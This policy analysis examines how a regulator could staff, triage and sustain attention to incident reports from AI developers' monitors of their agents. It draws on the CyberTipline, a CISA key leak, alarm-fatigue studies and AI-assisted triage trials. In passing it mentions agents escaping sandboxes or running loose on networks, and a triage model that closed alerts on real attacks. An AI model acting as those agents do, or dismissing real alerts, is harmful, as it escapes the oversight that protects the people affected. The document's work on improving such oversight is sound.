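Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the same hearing that people who can test advanced models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants CAISI to recruit them for "tours of duty", a few years in government before returning to industry. The AI Security Institute (AISI) already takes people on secondment and on consulting contracts, as well as hiring them directly. Its careers page describes one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews for technical posts, so it cannot recruit fast enough to handle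 a surge in alerts that lasts two weeks.

Short postings bring in recent knowledge but create conflicts of interest. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so many of the people who understand an OpenAI incident have worked at OpenAI or hope to. A receiving body can keep specialists away from reports about a former employer, but if two of its five specialists came from the company in question, only three can handle the report, and the wait for a specialist could rise steeply.

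Requiring security clearance shrinks the pool of candidates further. In 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a two-year post for an offensive-security researcher who could qualify for Developed Vetting, one of the country's most demanding clearances. The salary was between £45,505 and £51,465, well below AISI's usual offers. Not every incident handler would need that clearance, but some reports will describe working attacks or weapons research. Vetting can take months, so the receiving body would need to start clearing staff before an emergency.

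The receiving body also needs staff at night. Covering one desk around the clock takes 1,095 eight-hour shifts a year, or about five employees who each work 220 days. At $150,000 each, they would cost $750,000 a year, which even CAISSI could afford. California's Office of Emergency Services already runs a 24-hour warning centre, though its staff deal with fires and earthquakes. They could answer the telephone at night and call a specialist if the office has one on call. The state's most urgent reports, which are due within 24 hours, go to the police or another suitable authority. That authority has people on duty at night, but probably nobody who knows what an AI agent's logs should look like.

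Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that a government agency should learn of an incident within 24 hours and coordinate emergency containment if needed. The agency would then investigate the cause, with extensive access to the model and the developer's documents. Receiving reports requires a duty officer who can reach the right people quickly, while investigating requires researchers comparable to the developer's own, so the agency would need both kinds of staff.

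Even skilled investigators would depend on the developer. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and civil society. According to ExecutiveGov's summary of NIST's report on the workshop, model providers and cloud companies may hold the technical records and the means of repair. An AI system can also behave differently under the same conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident and have to rely on the original logs. Participants wanted contracts that require suppliers to report incidents, keep evidence and allow audits. Such contracts would help a government that buys from the developer, but would do little for one that only regulates it.

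Participants also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk. NIST plans to update its main incident response guide with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse and malfunction. Its workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, had proposed a similar update. NIST also plans tabletop exercises in which organisations rehearse an incident. None of this work has a deadline yet, and receiving bodies have to train their staff in the meantime.

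### The CyberTipline

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American charity, already receives automated reports in numbers like those in the worked example. US law requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse material when they find it, though it does not require them to look for it. Platforms send the reports to NCMEC's CyberTipline. Software does much of the detection by comparing uploaded files to fingerprints of known images. NCMEC's staff try to work out where the suspect is and pass the report to the police there, who are usually outside the United States.

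NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023, or about 99,000 a day, almost exactly the number of unreviewed alerts that the hypothetical developer's monitor raises. NCMEC's staff escalated nearly 64,000 of the year's reports, about one in 570, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. Most of the other reports concerned real images, but many repeated what the police already knew, concerned an image that thousands of people had shared in outrage, or lacked the details needed to find anyone.

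Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at the Stanford Internet Observatory interviewed 66 people from platforms, police forces, NCMEC and charities for *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024). Police officers said they had more reports than they could investigate and no good way to choose among them. Two reports could look alike until an investigation showed that one suspect was sharing an old picture and the other was abusing a child. Estimates of the share of American reports that led to an arrest ranged from about 5% to 8%. The arrest rate doesn't measure the system's precision, because a sound report may not lead to an arrest if nobody has time to pursue it.

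The Stanford team blamed much of the trouble on poor reports. Platforms often left out information about the suspect or failed to mark an image as a widely shared meme, sometimes because their engineers had given the reporting form little attention. NCMEC wanted better software to sort reports and spot links between them, but it struggled to keep engineers because technology companies could pay them more.

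Automation at the platforms also created more work for the recipients. American courts have treated NCMEC as part of the government under search law. If nobody at the platform has viewed a file, NCMEC's staff may be unable to open it, and the police may need a warrant to do so. Platforms did not always record whether a person had viewed a file. A few seconds of human review at the platform could therefore save an officer hours. AI developers will face a similar choice over who checks their alerts.

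The number of reports fell to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because NCMEC had begun letting platforms bundle many reports about one viral image into a single report. Those reports covered 29.2 million separate incidents, so bundling removed almost nine million items from the queue without discarding any incidents. NCMEC suspects that much of the remaining fall of seven million reflects encrypted messaging that platforms can no longer scan, which would make that fall less welcome.

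In 2024, Congress gave police more time to investigate reports by requiring platforms to keep the evidence for a year instead of 90 days. Officers had found that some of it was gone by the time they reached the report. The same law added to their workload by requiring platforms to also report the enticement of children online. Those reports almost tripled in 2024, to about 546,000.

In 2025 NCMEC received more than a million reports connected with AI, compared with 67,000 the year before. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority came from Amazon, which had scanned material collected to train its AI models. Amazon told Bloomberg that it had deliberately set an over-inclusive threshold, which produced many false positives. NCMEC said that the reports did not include the source of the material, so there was little anyone could do with them. The low threshold looked cautious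 from Amazon's side and put little burden on the company, because NCMEC had to deal with the results.

The CyberTipline's software mostly looks for copies of images that somebody has already identified, while an AI monitor has to judge what an agent was trying to do. Reports about agents would probably take longer to check and contain more mistakes, so the staffing problem would be worse at the same volume.

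### CISA's leaked keys

An intake can also fail when it has only one report to handle. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, advises other organisations on how to handle warnings about security flaws. In May 2026 a researcher tried to warn CISA about a leak of its own. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) describes the incident using the agency's and the researcher's accounts.

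Guillaume Valadon works for GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for passwords and keys left there by mistake. He found keys to CISA's account on Amazon's cloud service for government, along with other internal information, in a public repository. Nine notification e-mails went unanswered. Other attempts to alert CISA included writing to the contractor involved and using the agency's platform for reporting vulnerabilities, which is meant for flaws that affect the wider community, not for problems at CISA itself. CISA found out about the keys on May 15, when a journalist asked about them.

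CISA then lost more time because it had no plan for an incident involving its cloud accounts or GitHub (the site that hosts much of the world's public code), so staff had to write one while dealing with the leak. Replacing the keys also took longer than expected because so many of the agency's systems, and those of its partners, depended on one another.

Two senior CISA officials published an account of this on July 9 and admitted that the agency's reporting channels "were not well defined". Six days later, CISA and four allied agencies issued a guide for software suppliers. It recommends keeping security reports separate from ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them, and acknowledging each report within two or three business days. CISA itself adds that organisations should publish their reporting instructions in several prominent places.

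It isn't clear how many of the nine e-mails went to CISA itself and how many to the contractor. Either way, the load was negligible, so the queueing formula would not have predicted the delay and a larger staff would not have prevented it. No one had made clear where such a warning should go or who should act on it. OpenAI's notice to the Australian government, sent to a public mailbox, could easily have been delayed too.

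The guide's window of two or three business days suits a software flaw that has existed for years, but an agent loose on somebody's network needs a response the same night. A receiving body can easily test whether it would respond in time by having a colleague send a realistic but fictitious report at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and measuring how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to act.

### More staff or fewer alerts

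One way to compare the two remedies is to calculate how much money the regulator saves for each true report it loses. Suppose the developer in the worked example makes its review stricter, so that it passes on half as many false alerts and a tenth fewer true ones. The regulator then receives about 573 reports a day instead of 1,081 and needs 48 analysts on duty instead of 90. It needs about 70 fewer employees and saves about $10.5 million a year, but it receives no report of eight true events a day, or about 2,900 a year. The saving is roughly $3,600 for each unreported event.

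If those events are at all serious, catching one is worth more than $3,600, so in principle the regulator should hire the analysts. But it may not be able to find seventy people who understand AI agents, will accept government pay and can pass vetting, even with the largest budget a legislature would approve. If the number of sessions doubles the next year and the developer keeps its threshold, the regulator will have to find another 150 employees to keep up.

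Some ways of reducing the load avoid this choice. Grouping reports with the same cause, as NCMEC now does, removes duplicates while keeping a record of the events behind them. Requiring the developer to attach the agent's instructions and the relevant logs would let analysts read each report faster, and cutting the average reading time from 30 minutes to 15 would reduce the number of analysts needed as much as halving the number of reports. Both measures shift some of the work back to the developer, which can usually do it fastest.

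The calculation is much easier for today's reports, which come to about five a week by the higher of TechRadar's two counts. If each took one person a full week to investigate, five investigators would be fully occupied, and seven would have enough slack to keep the queue short. Covering a desk around the clock would take five more people, for a total of about a dozen staff at a cost of under $2 million a year. A government could start recruiting them now, before deciding whether to accept a live feed.

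## Alert fatigue

Even if a regulator has enough analysts to read every report, those analysts must keep taking the reports seriously. Alert fatigue occurs when people respond less to alerts after receiving many false or trivial ones. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* describes hospital staff who become desensitised to patient monitors and respond slowly or not at all.

Alert fatigue can look the same from outside as overload or rational discounting. Overload means people have too little time for the alerts they receive. Rational discounting means they ignore some alerts because they correctly believe that most are false. Suppose an analyst closes a report without opening the attached logs. An overloaded analyst would have read them given another hour. A discounting analyst has the time, but knows that only one report in 13 is true and has decided that this one doesn't justify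 half an hour's work. An analyst with alert fatigue would agree, if asked, that the logs were worth opening, but has closed so many harmless reports that closing them has become a habit.

Hiring more people solves overload, but it won't change the mind of an analyst who has correctly judged that most alerts are false, and it may not break a habit of dismissing them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes agents that produce more than people can review from repeated approval requests that make review reflexive. Most studies record whether people responded but not why, and there is no agreed way to measure alarm fatigue.

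### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

An alarm influences people both when it sounds and when it is silent. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler call the tendency to act on an alert "compliance" and the tendency to take no action without one "reliance". An analyst complies by investigating a flagged session, while a regulator shows reliance if it leaves a developer alone because the developer has sent no reports. In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance.

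In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding manual task and interrupted them with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest answered all of the alarms or none.

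If alarms look alike, each is equally likely to be true, so answering all of them or none makes more sense than matching the response rate to the share that are true. An analyst team that matched its effort to the 7.5% precision in the worked example would read 81 of the 1,081 daily reports. If it chose them at random, it would find about six of the 81 true ones. Real analysts would do better because reports differ in content, and Bliss and colleagues did not test reliability below 25%. But their experiment suggests that people who know an alarm is unreliable will ignore some alarms even when answering every one would be worthwhile.

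Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, separated the effects of false alarms and misses. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge for failures. Some had no alarm, some had a perfect one, some had one that caught all 40 failures but also sounded falsely 32 times, and the rest had one that never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

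The students whose alarm gave false alarms still responded to 93% of the true ones, but they also accepted 35% of the false ones as real. They told failures from normal readings less accurately than students who had no alarm at all, and they tracked the target worse than students with the perfect alarm. Their tracking was worse even while their alarm was silent, apparently because they no longer trusted it and kept checking the gauge. The students whose alarm missed failures responded whenever it sounded and caught 95% of the failures it missed. False alarms therefore damaged both compliance with the alarm and reliance on its silence, while misses damaged only reliance.

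Lowering an alarm threshold increases false alarms but reduces misses. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, had student pilots do a tracking task while an imperfect alert warned of nearby aircraft. In one experiment false alerts and misses were equally common, and in another a lower threshold produced four false alerts for every miss. With the lower threshold, the pilots complied less with the alerts, but they judged conflicts more accurately and tracked better, apparently because fewer misses let them concentrate on flying while the alert was silent. This is a reason not to treat every false alarm as a loss, although these pilots could check a warning with a glance at the corner of their screen.

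### Hospitals, tornadoes and security teams

Intensive care is the usual example of alert fatigue. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm for 461 adult patients over 31 days, more than 2.5 million in total. Nurses trained for the study checked 12,671 arrhythmia alarms and found that 88.8% were false. A review, *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, reports that 85–99% of intensive-care alarms are false or clinically insignificant, and that nurses spend about 35% of their working time reacting to them.

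These counts show that nurses have good reason to stop listening, but they don't measure whether nurses do. Spending a third of a shift on alarms is also a sign of overload. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 German nurses in early 2024, found no significant difference in fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. A sample this small could easily have missed a modest difference, but the result doesn't support the idea that time away from the alarms restores attention.

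For tornado warnings, false alarm rates can be compared with actual deaths. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) modelled casualties from tornadoes since 1986, comparing parts of the United States with different shares of false warnings and controlling for other influences. An increase of one standard deviation in an area's share of false warnings was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. The association is large, but the study did not observe anyone ignoring a warning, and places with many false warnings may differ in ways the model left out. Later research on how people respond to tornado warnings has had mixed results. Householders deciding whether to shelter also differ from analysts who are paid to check alerts.

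The work of security analysts is much closer to a regulator's. In security operations centres, they sort alerts from software that monitors an organisation's network. Yang and colleagues (2024) collected four years of alerts from one centre, 115 million in all, and found only 11 successful attacks in that period. In 2013, malware-detection software at the American retailer Target raised an alarm about an intrusion. A security team in Bangalore passed the warning to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action, and the hackers stole customers' card details.

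Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, recount the Target case and note that false alarms may have made Target's team sceptical. They surveyed 20 security staff and interviewed 21 at seven centres. Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The title comes from an analyst who said 99% of the alarms were false but the team still had to look at them.

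Most of that 99% were what another analyst called "benign triggers", alarms that correctly detect something the organisation has a good reason to allow. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. Every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that hackers use. The security team could not switch the rule off because it also catches real attacks. AI monitors have the same difficulty with authorised hacking tests and requested deletions.

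The study describes what a small, mostly British group of analysts said about their work, so it cannot show how often they missed a true alarm. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, by Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), found that analysts were often right about which alarms were real threats but struggled to justify their decisions with accurate evidence. That may be enough for a company, but a regulator may have to defend its decision to a court or the developer.

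### Air-traffic controllers

The best evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from a study of air traffic controllers at work. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close, to see whether and how quickly controllers had changed an aircraft's course. Across five facilities, 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them, and aircraft there did not come too close more often.

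The controllers often acted before the alert sounded. They were already watching the aircraft and used the alert as a backup, so false alarms had little influence on their view of the traffic. A regulator's analyst cannot watch an AI agent and depends on the report, so the result is much less reassuring for AI than for aviation. Five facilities are also too few to rule out a modest effect.

A rate of 47% is not especially high. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in American en-route centres were nuisances. The estimate drew partly on whether controllers responded, so it cannot show that they ignored warnings they should have heeded. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that most alerts received no response, but many were very brief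 and may have needed none. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) found that 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in West African airspace were false. That proportion is as high as any in the security centres, though controllers received only about one alert a day.

### People who review AI agents

Nobody seems to have measured alert fatigue in people who review AI safety alerts for a living. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on human oversight of AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

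The closest field evidence concerns users of agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users let agents act without approval more often than new users did, but also interrupted them more often. Fewer checks therefore do not always indicate fatigue. These users may have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, which they could recognize because they had set the task themselves.

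Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated alert fatigue with 125 actions by coding agents, about two-thirds of which needed a person's approval or should have been blocked. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes up to a fixed capacity, after which reliability fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when every action was sent to the reviewer, compared with 42% when only the riskiest 64% of actions were sent.

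More review can therefore make a system less safe, if people tire in this way. Turan assumed the decline and did not measure it, and says the result is a reason to run a study with real reviewers. The reviewer in the model also never takes a break. The model's practical value is in showing that an office would need to measure how many reports a person can read before the quality of their decisions drops.

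### A government office with many developers

A body that receives AI safety alerts resembles an outside firm that runs security centres for several clients. Alahmadi and colleagues describe how analysts at such firms can lack basic knowledge about their clients. One analyst investigated heavy traffic from a client to another company before learning that the client had just bought it. Another was puzzled by a client with no traffic on Fridays, which turned out to be a day off there. Some government clients classified their network diagrams, so the analysts could not see them. An AI regulator would face similar gaps at every developer and would have to ask about things that any employee could quickly explain.

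Outside firms also tended to forward every suspicious alarm because they feared looking incompetent or being fined. A developer might send a regulator doubtful reports for similar reasons.

*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* warns that when a system gives frequent false alerts and sounds the same as other alarms, controllers may come to disregard them all. Similarly, if one AI developer sends a regulator hundreds of trivial reports in the same format as everyone else's, analysts may become less responsive to other developers' reports too. The regulator could limit this by tracking how many of each developer's past reports were true.

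Keeping that record requires knowing how cases ended. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, the screen flashed green or red after every 30-second trial to show whether the student's response was right. A regulator may wait months to learn an outcome or never learn it. Analysts may then start to count unresolved reports as false, which would lower their estimate of precision even if the developer's reports were getting better.

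A lack of alerts can also be a problem, because it can mean that a monitor is not running, as with Anthropic's biological-weapons filters. Laboratory subjects who distrusted a silent alarm could check the gauge. A regulator could similarly ask each developer at regular intervals to confirm that its monitors are working.

At today's rate of about five disclosed incidents a week, an office is unlikely to suffer from alert fatigue, but fatigue would become a serious concern if the office accepted a live feed of alerts.

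### Remedies for tired readers

A graded alarm distinguishes a probable danger from a possible one. Wickens and Colcombe compared a two-level alert with a three-level version that added "maybe", and found no overall benefit. In their first experiment, the extra level sped up responses when the pilots' other task was easy and slowed them when it was hard. They also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite pattern, in which graded alerts helped on the alerted task when the other task was hard. Grading may still help an office decide what to read first, but there is little reason to expect it to keep people alert.

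Stating a probability, such as "one in 13 reports like this is true", is a finer form of grading. It would correct analysts who think the odds are worse than they are. But if analysts match their effort to the odds, an accurate low figure could lead them to skip more reports. The probability should therefore come with an instruction, such as to open the logs for every report with a greater than one in 50 chance of being true.

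Feedback on outcomes is sensible but does not solve the problem. The students in Dixon and colleagues' study received it immediately, and false alarms still harmed their performance. In security centres, feedback is most clearly useful for improving the alarms. Some teams review past alarms with the client, find out which ones the client did not want, and adjust the rules.

Planted test cases are fictitious reports that a supervisor mixes in with real ones. Airport security does this by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. In the worked example, planting 11 reports a day would add 1% to the load and occupy about one of the 90 analysts. After a month the regulator would have 330 results, enough to estimate a miss rate of 10% to within about three percentage points. Planted cases would also give analysts regular practice with reports that look true, with prompt feedback.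 The regulator would need to choose clear cases and intercept them before anyone called the police. None of the alarm studies described here tested this remedy, but it would at least show whether analysts were missing too many reports.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends moving people between tasks and tracking how often they accept an agent's output as fatigue grows. Regulators could easily track how often analysts dismiss reports. If the rate rose from 90% in the morning to 99% by late afternoon, with reports assigned at random, fatigue would be a likely explanation. Moving tired analysts to other tasks may help, but it would not change the view of someone who has correctly learned that most reports are false.

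### Why a higher threshold is a poor cure

The obvious response to alert fatigue is to raise the alarm threshold so that people see fewer alerts. Whether this helps depends on a simple product:

true events acted on = true alerts raised × share of true alerts that readers act on

In the earlier table, moving from the "medium" threshold to the "high" one reduces true alerts from 90 a day to 60. The change is worthwhile only if the share of true alerts that readers act on rises to more than 1.5 times what it was. If they acted on 40% before, or 36 a day, they would have to act on more than 60% afterwards to do better.

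Overloaded readers might well improve that much, because the higher threshold cuts the total number of alerts by about 90%. Readers who discount alerts have little reason to improve, since precision rises only from 0.09% to 0.6%. Even at the "very high" setting, precision is 2.9%, far below the 25% at which Bliss and colleagues' students ignored most alarms. The higher threshold also keeps 30 events from reaching a person, so the absence of an alert is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

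Removing benign triggers avoids this trade-off. If a developer gives its monitor the schedule of authorised hacking tests, the monitor can stop flagging them and keep the same threshold for everything else. Analysts interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues had more respect for alarms they had designed for a particular organisation than for generic ones. A regulator cannot design such alarms from outside, but it can tell each developer which kinds of report keep turning out to be harmless.

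## Using AI models to sort incoming alerts

A regulator can run its own software on the reports it receives, even though it cannot redesign a developer's monitor. The regulator in the worked example receives 1,081 reports a day, 81 of them true, and needs about 90 analysts to read them all. If an AI model could remove the 1,000 false reports, seven analysts could read the rest. No model is that accurate, and how much damage its mistakes do depends on which part of the work the regulator gives it.

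### Seven steps that software could take over

| Step | What a mistake costs | Can a person catch it cheaply? |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticating the sender | A hoax sets off an emergency response, or a genuine report waits | Yes, by calling the developer on a number already on file |
| Merging duplicates | A separate incident disappears into another one's file | Only by opening the merged reports |
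| Extracting facts | A wrong date, model or harm carries through to every later step | Yes, if each fact links to the sentence it came from, though omissions are harder to see |
| Classing by severity tier | A grave event gets a slow response | Yes if the tier is too high, because someone soon reads the report; no if it is too low |
| Ranking within the queue | A serious report waits behind trivial ones | Only once someone reaches the report |
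| Drafting questions to the developer | The developer wastes time on a bad question, or learns a competitor's secret from it | Yes, by reading the draft before it goes out |
| Routing to another agency | An urgent report sits with an office that cannot act on it | Only if that office sends it back |

Authentication hardly needs AI, because a registered developer can sign its reports digitally, and a signature is better proof of origin than anything a language model could infer from the wording. But a regulator can't refuse all unsigned reports, because members of the public may send them too. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, more than 2,000 companies have registered to report to the CyberTipline, yet about 170,000 of that year's reports came from the public, including 5,700 from victims.

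Duplicate reports are easy to merge when they contain exact copies. Of the 29.4 million images that companies sent to the CyberTipline in 2025, 13.9 million were unique, and software recognises the ones that staff have already labelled. Reports about AI agents can be harder to merge because they are written descriptions, and two descriptions of the same incident may share few words.

Drug regulators have the same difficulty. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for duplicates in the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects. It treats two reports as more likely to concern the same patient if they share a rare drug than if they share a common one. An older version judged rarity by worldwide figures, which made unrelated patients look alike in countries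 with unusual patterns of drug use. In one African country, that version would have removed 5,679 of 19,042 reports, or 30%. A doctor checked 15 of the pairs it matched there and found no real duplicates.

The new version uses each country's own figures and would remove only 286 of those reports. Even so, just 54% of the drug reports it matched worldwide were true duplicates, compared with 92% of the vaccine reports. An AI regulator could have the older version's problem with a small developer whose agents do unusual work, because the developer's reports might all look like repeats of the first. Linking suspected duplicates would be safer than deleting them. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) matched new reports to known cases in the AI Incident Database. A similar tool could show an analyst the most likely matches and let the analyst decide.

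When AI models extract facts, their mistakes tend to look plausible. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) used a language model to identify, from news reports, which of 171 work tasks each of 286 incidents involved. The model's agreement with the researchers, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.76, below the standard they had set from their own agreement with each other. Its main error was naming tasks that sounded reasonable but did not fit the industry. An analyst would have less reason to check an answer like that than a blank field.

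Counting victims is harder still. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The model found 12 matching entries for 2025 and estimated that they covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six entries were about individual people. The other six were safety tests and general accounts, such as a warning from a professional association, and they accounted for nearly all of the total despite describing no particular victim. A regulator that used that total to assign a severity tier without reading the entries could badly misjudge the year's severity.

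Regulators could instead ask the sender for the facts in a fixed form. MeriTalk (2026) reports that CISA's new incident form, released in November, uses a standard vocabulary for attack techniques so that the agency can compare reports and spot connections. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to state which model was involved and whether it left its sandbox, which would also make them responsible for the answers.

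The type of text affects how reliably a model can assign severity tiers. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three language models vote on the category of 6,639 AI incidents, and it treats the results as less reliable for incidents described in news style than for those in technical advisories. Members of the public are more likely to write in something like news style. Tiers also differ between institutions. *Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports* (2025) used radiotherapy reports from two systems. One scored severity from 0 to 4 and the other used words from "minor" to "critical", and the closest match it found was to count everything above "minor" as high severity. A model trained on California's tiers would need similar adjustments before Europe could use it.

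Drafting questions is probably the safest use, because someone can read a question in seconds. It would also fill gaps. As Sidhu and colleagues point out, the European Commission's reporting template has a field for an incident's end date but doesn't specify whether that means the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. A model could draft a question to every developer about which date it meant.

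Routing mistakes take longer to notice. Software companies use the term "bug tossing" for what happens when a misdirected bug report passes from team to team until it reaches someone who can fix the bug. *Triage in Software Engineering* (2025) attributes this partly to the people who sort the reports, who cannot know every developer's expertise and workload. A model might have more of this information, but that won't help if the report lacks the necessary facts. More than 10% of the reports that companies sent to the CyberTipline in 2025 lacked enough information to show where the offence took place. An agency that forwards a report should therefore keep it open until the recipient confirms that it has taken the case.

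### Ranking reports and dismissing them

An AI model can rank reports so that analysts read the most serious ones first, or dismiss some so that nobody reads them. Only dismissal saves much work. Even with a perfect ranking, the regulator still needs 90 analysts to read all 1,081 daily reports, though it finds the serious cases sooner.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated a company's security team facing 73 attacks, with and without a language model acting on alerts. When a person reviewed every alert, the team contained 32 attacks and did 76 reviews a day. When the model could isolate a suspect computer or user, or close an alert, wherever it was confident, people did six reviews a day, but the team contained 17 attacks. The median containment time fell from 29 minutes to 9. The model had classified some of the uncontained attacks as harmless and closed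 their alerts. It also took about two actions a day against innocent targets.

Fixed rules can dismiss alerts without a language model. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), such rules sorted 10,453 findings about AI agents, sending 243 to people and the other 10,210 to automatic tracking with no human review. The paper calls this a 43-fold reduction, but that figure measures only how much reading people avoided and doesn't show whether any of the 10,210 findings was serious.

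An office can also end up dismissing reports without deciding to, since an overloaded team may never reach the bottom of a ranked queue. Recording how many reports remain unread after a set time would at least show when this happens.

Dismissing alerts in bulk can discard real cases, as Amazon's reports to the CyberTipline show. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire* (2026), Amazon reviewed the more than one million reports it had filed in 2025 and found that 99.6% were false positives. The remaining 4,376 were confirmed abuse material. A filter that rejected every Amazon report would have been 99.6% accurate but would have missed all 4,376. The loss might have been small in this case, because the reports gave NCMEC little to act on.

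Keeping weak reports is an easy precaution. NCMEC's *The CyberTipline* (2026) says that the police retain reports with too little information to pursue, in case new details emerge. A stricter safeguard is to let software move a report up the queue but never close it. Canada's visa triage system has a similar rule. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of that system, describes it as "positive-only" because automation can help an applicant but cannot refuse one. A rule like this for alerts would protect against wrongful dismissals, but it would require the 90 analysts.

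### A trial at a child-protection hotline

The best evidence that ranking helps comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in an American county where teams of about five social workers decide each morning which reported families to investigate. The teams have a few minutes for each family and send an investigator to about 30%.

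For a randomly chosen set of families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that estimated how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years, based on welfare records that the workers could already see. Teams consulted it in at least 73% of decisions. Children in these families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children whose teams had no score, although the overall rate of investigation stayed the same.

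The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score let them spend less time looking up a family's history and more time asking how its circumstances had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that following the score alone would have produced worse results. They couldn't test this directly because a trial arm without human decisions was legally and practically impossible.

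An AI regulator would struggle to build such a tool. The score came from a fairly simple statistical model trained on years of past cases with known outcomes, whereas few AI incidents have been investigated to a conclusion. Grimon and Mills could also use hospital records to measure harm independently of the agency's decisions. If the regulator judged its model by whether analysts agreed with it, it would count a mistake made by both as a success.

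### Drug, finance and police agencies

Other public bodies have published much less. In 2026 the FDA began merging seven databases, which together received about 6 million reports a year on drugs, devices and other products. It expects to save about $120 million over five years, but its announcement gives no figures for how accurately software sorts the reports.

Kim, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, found 83 studies of language models in drug safety. The hardest step is judging whether the drug caused the reaction, and Citeline's *AI and Adverse Events* reports that FDA officials think this still requires human expertise. *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* calls the models' performance at this step "still suboptimal", but describes manual assessment as increasingly unsustainable.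 A regulator faces much the same judgement when deciding whether an AI agent disobeyed or an attacker tricked it.

Financial intelligence units receive banks' reports of suspicious transactions. Free Press Journal's *Financial Intelligence Unit Upgrades Suspicious Transaction Analysis With AI And Machine Learning* reports that India's unit now uses AI to analyse them, but no such unit appears to have published measurements of how well this works. The Paypers' *ThetaRay warns that Europe's AML system reaches its breaking point* repeats claims by ThetaRay, which sells AI for detecting money laundering, that under 3.5% of the reports to the Dutch unit in 2024 were suspicious and that the French unit could act on only 5%. Those figures, if correct, show that the units have a serious sorting problem, but they are not evidence that AI can solve it.

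The police figures also come from a vendor. Writing for Google in *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM*, Brooks (2026) forecasts that the company's tools will cut forensic analysis times by 80% to 90% in a Costa Rican pilot. Google also reports an actual outcome, saying that translating reports into Thai helped the police identify 47 victims. It gives no comparison with untranslated reports.

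Google's software has also begun tagging images that are probably AI-generated in its reports to NCMEC, so that police can look first for real children in danger. In 30 days it tagged about 50,000 files, or 6% of those it analysed. Google says the tag is not a final determination, and it published no error rate. The most serious error would be to tag a photograph of a real child as AI-generated, because that report might then get lower priority.

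### Checking dismissals with a random sample

If the regulator does let a model dismiss reports, people can read a random sample of the dismissals and look for true events. Let *q* be the share of dismissed reports that are true. The chance that a random sample of *n* contains none of them is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with an empty sample:

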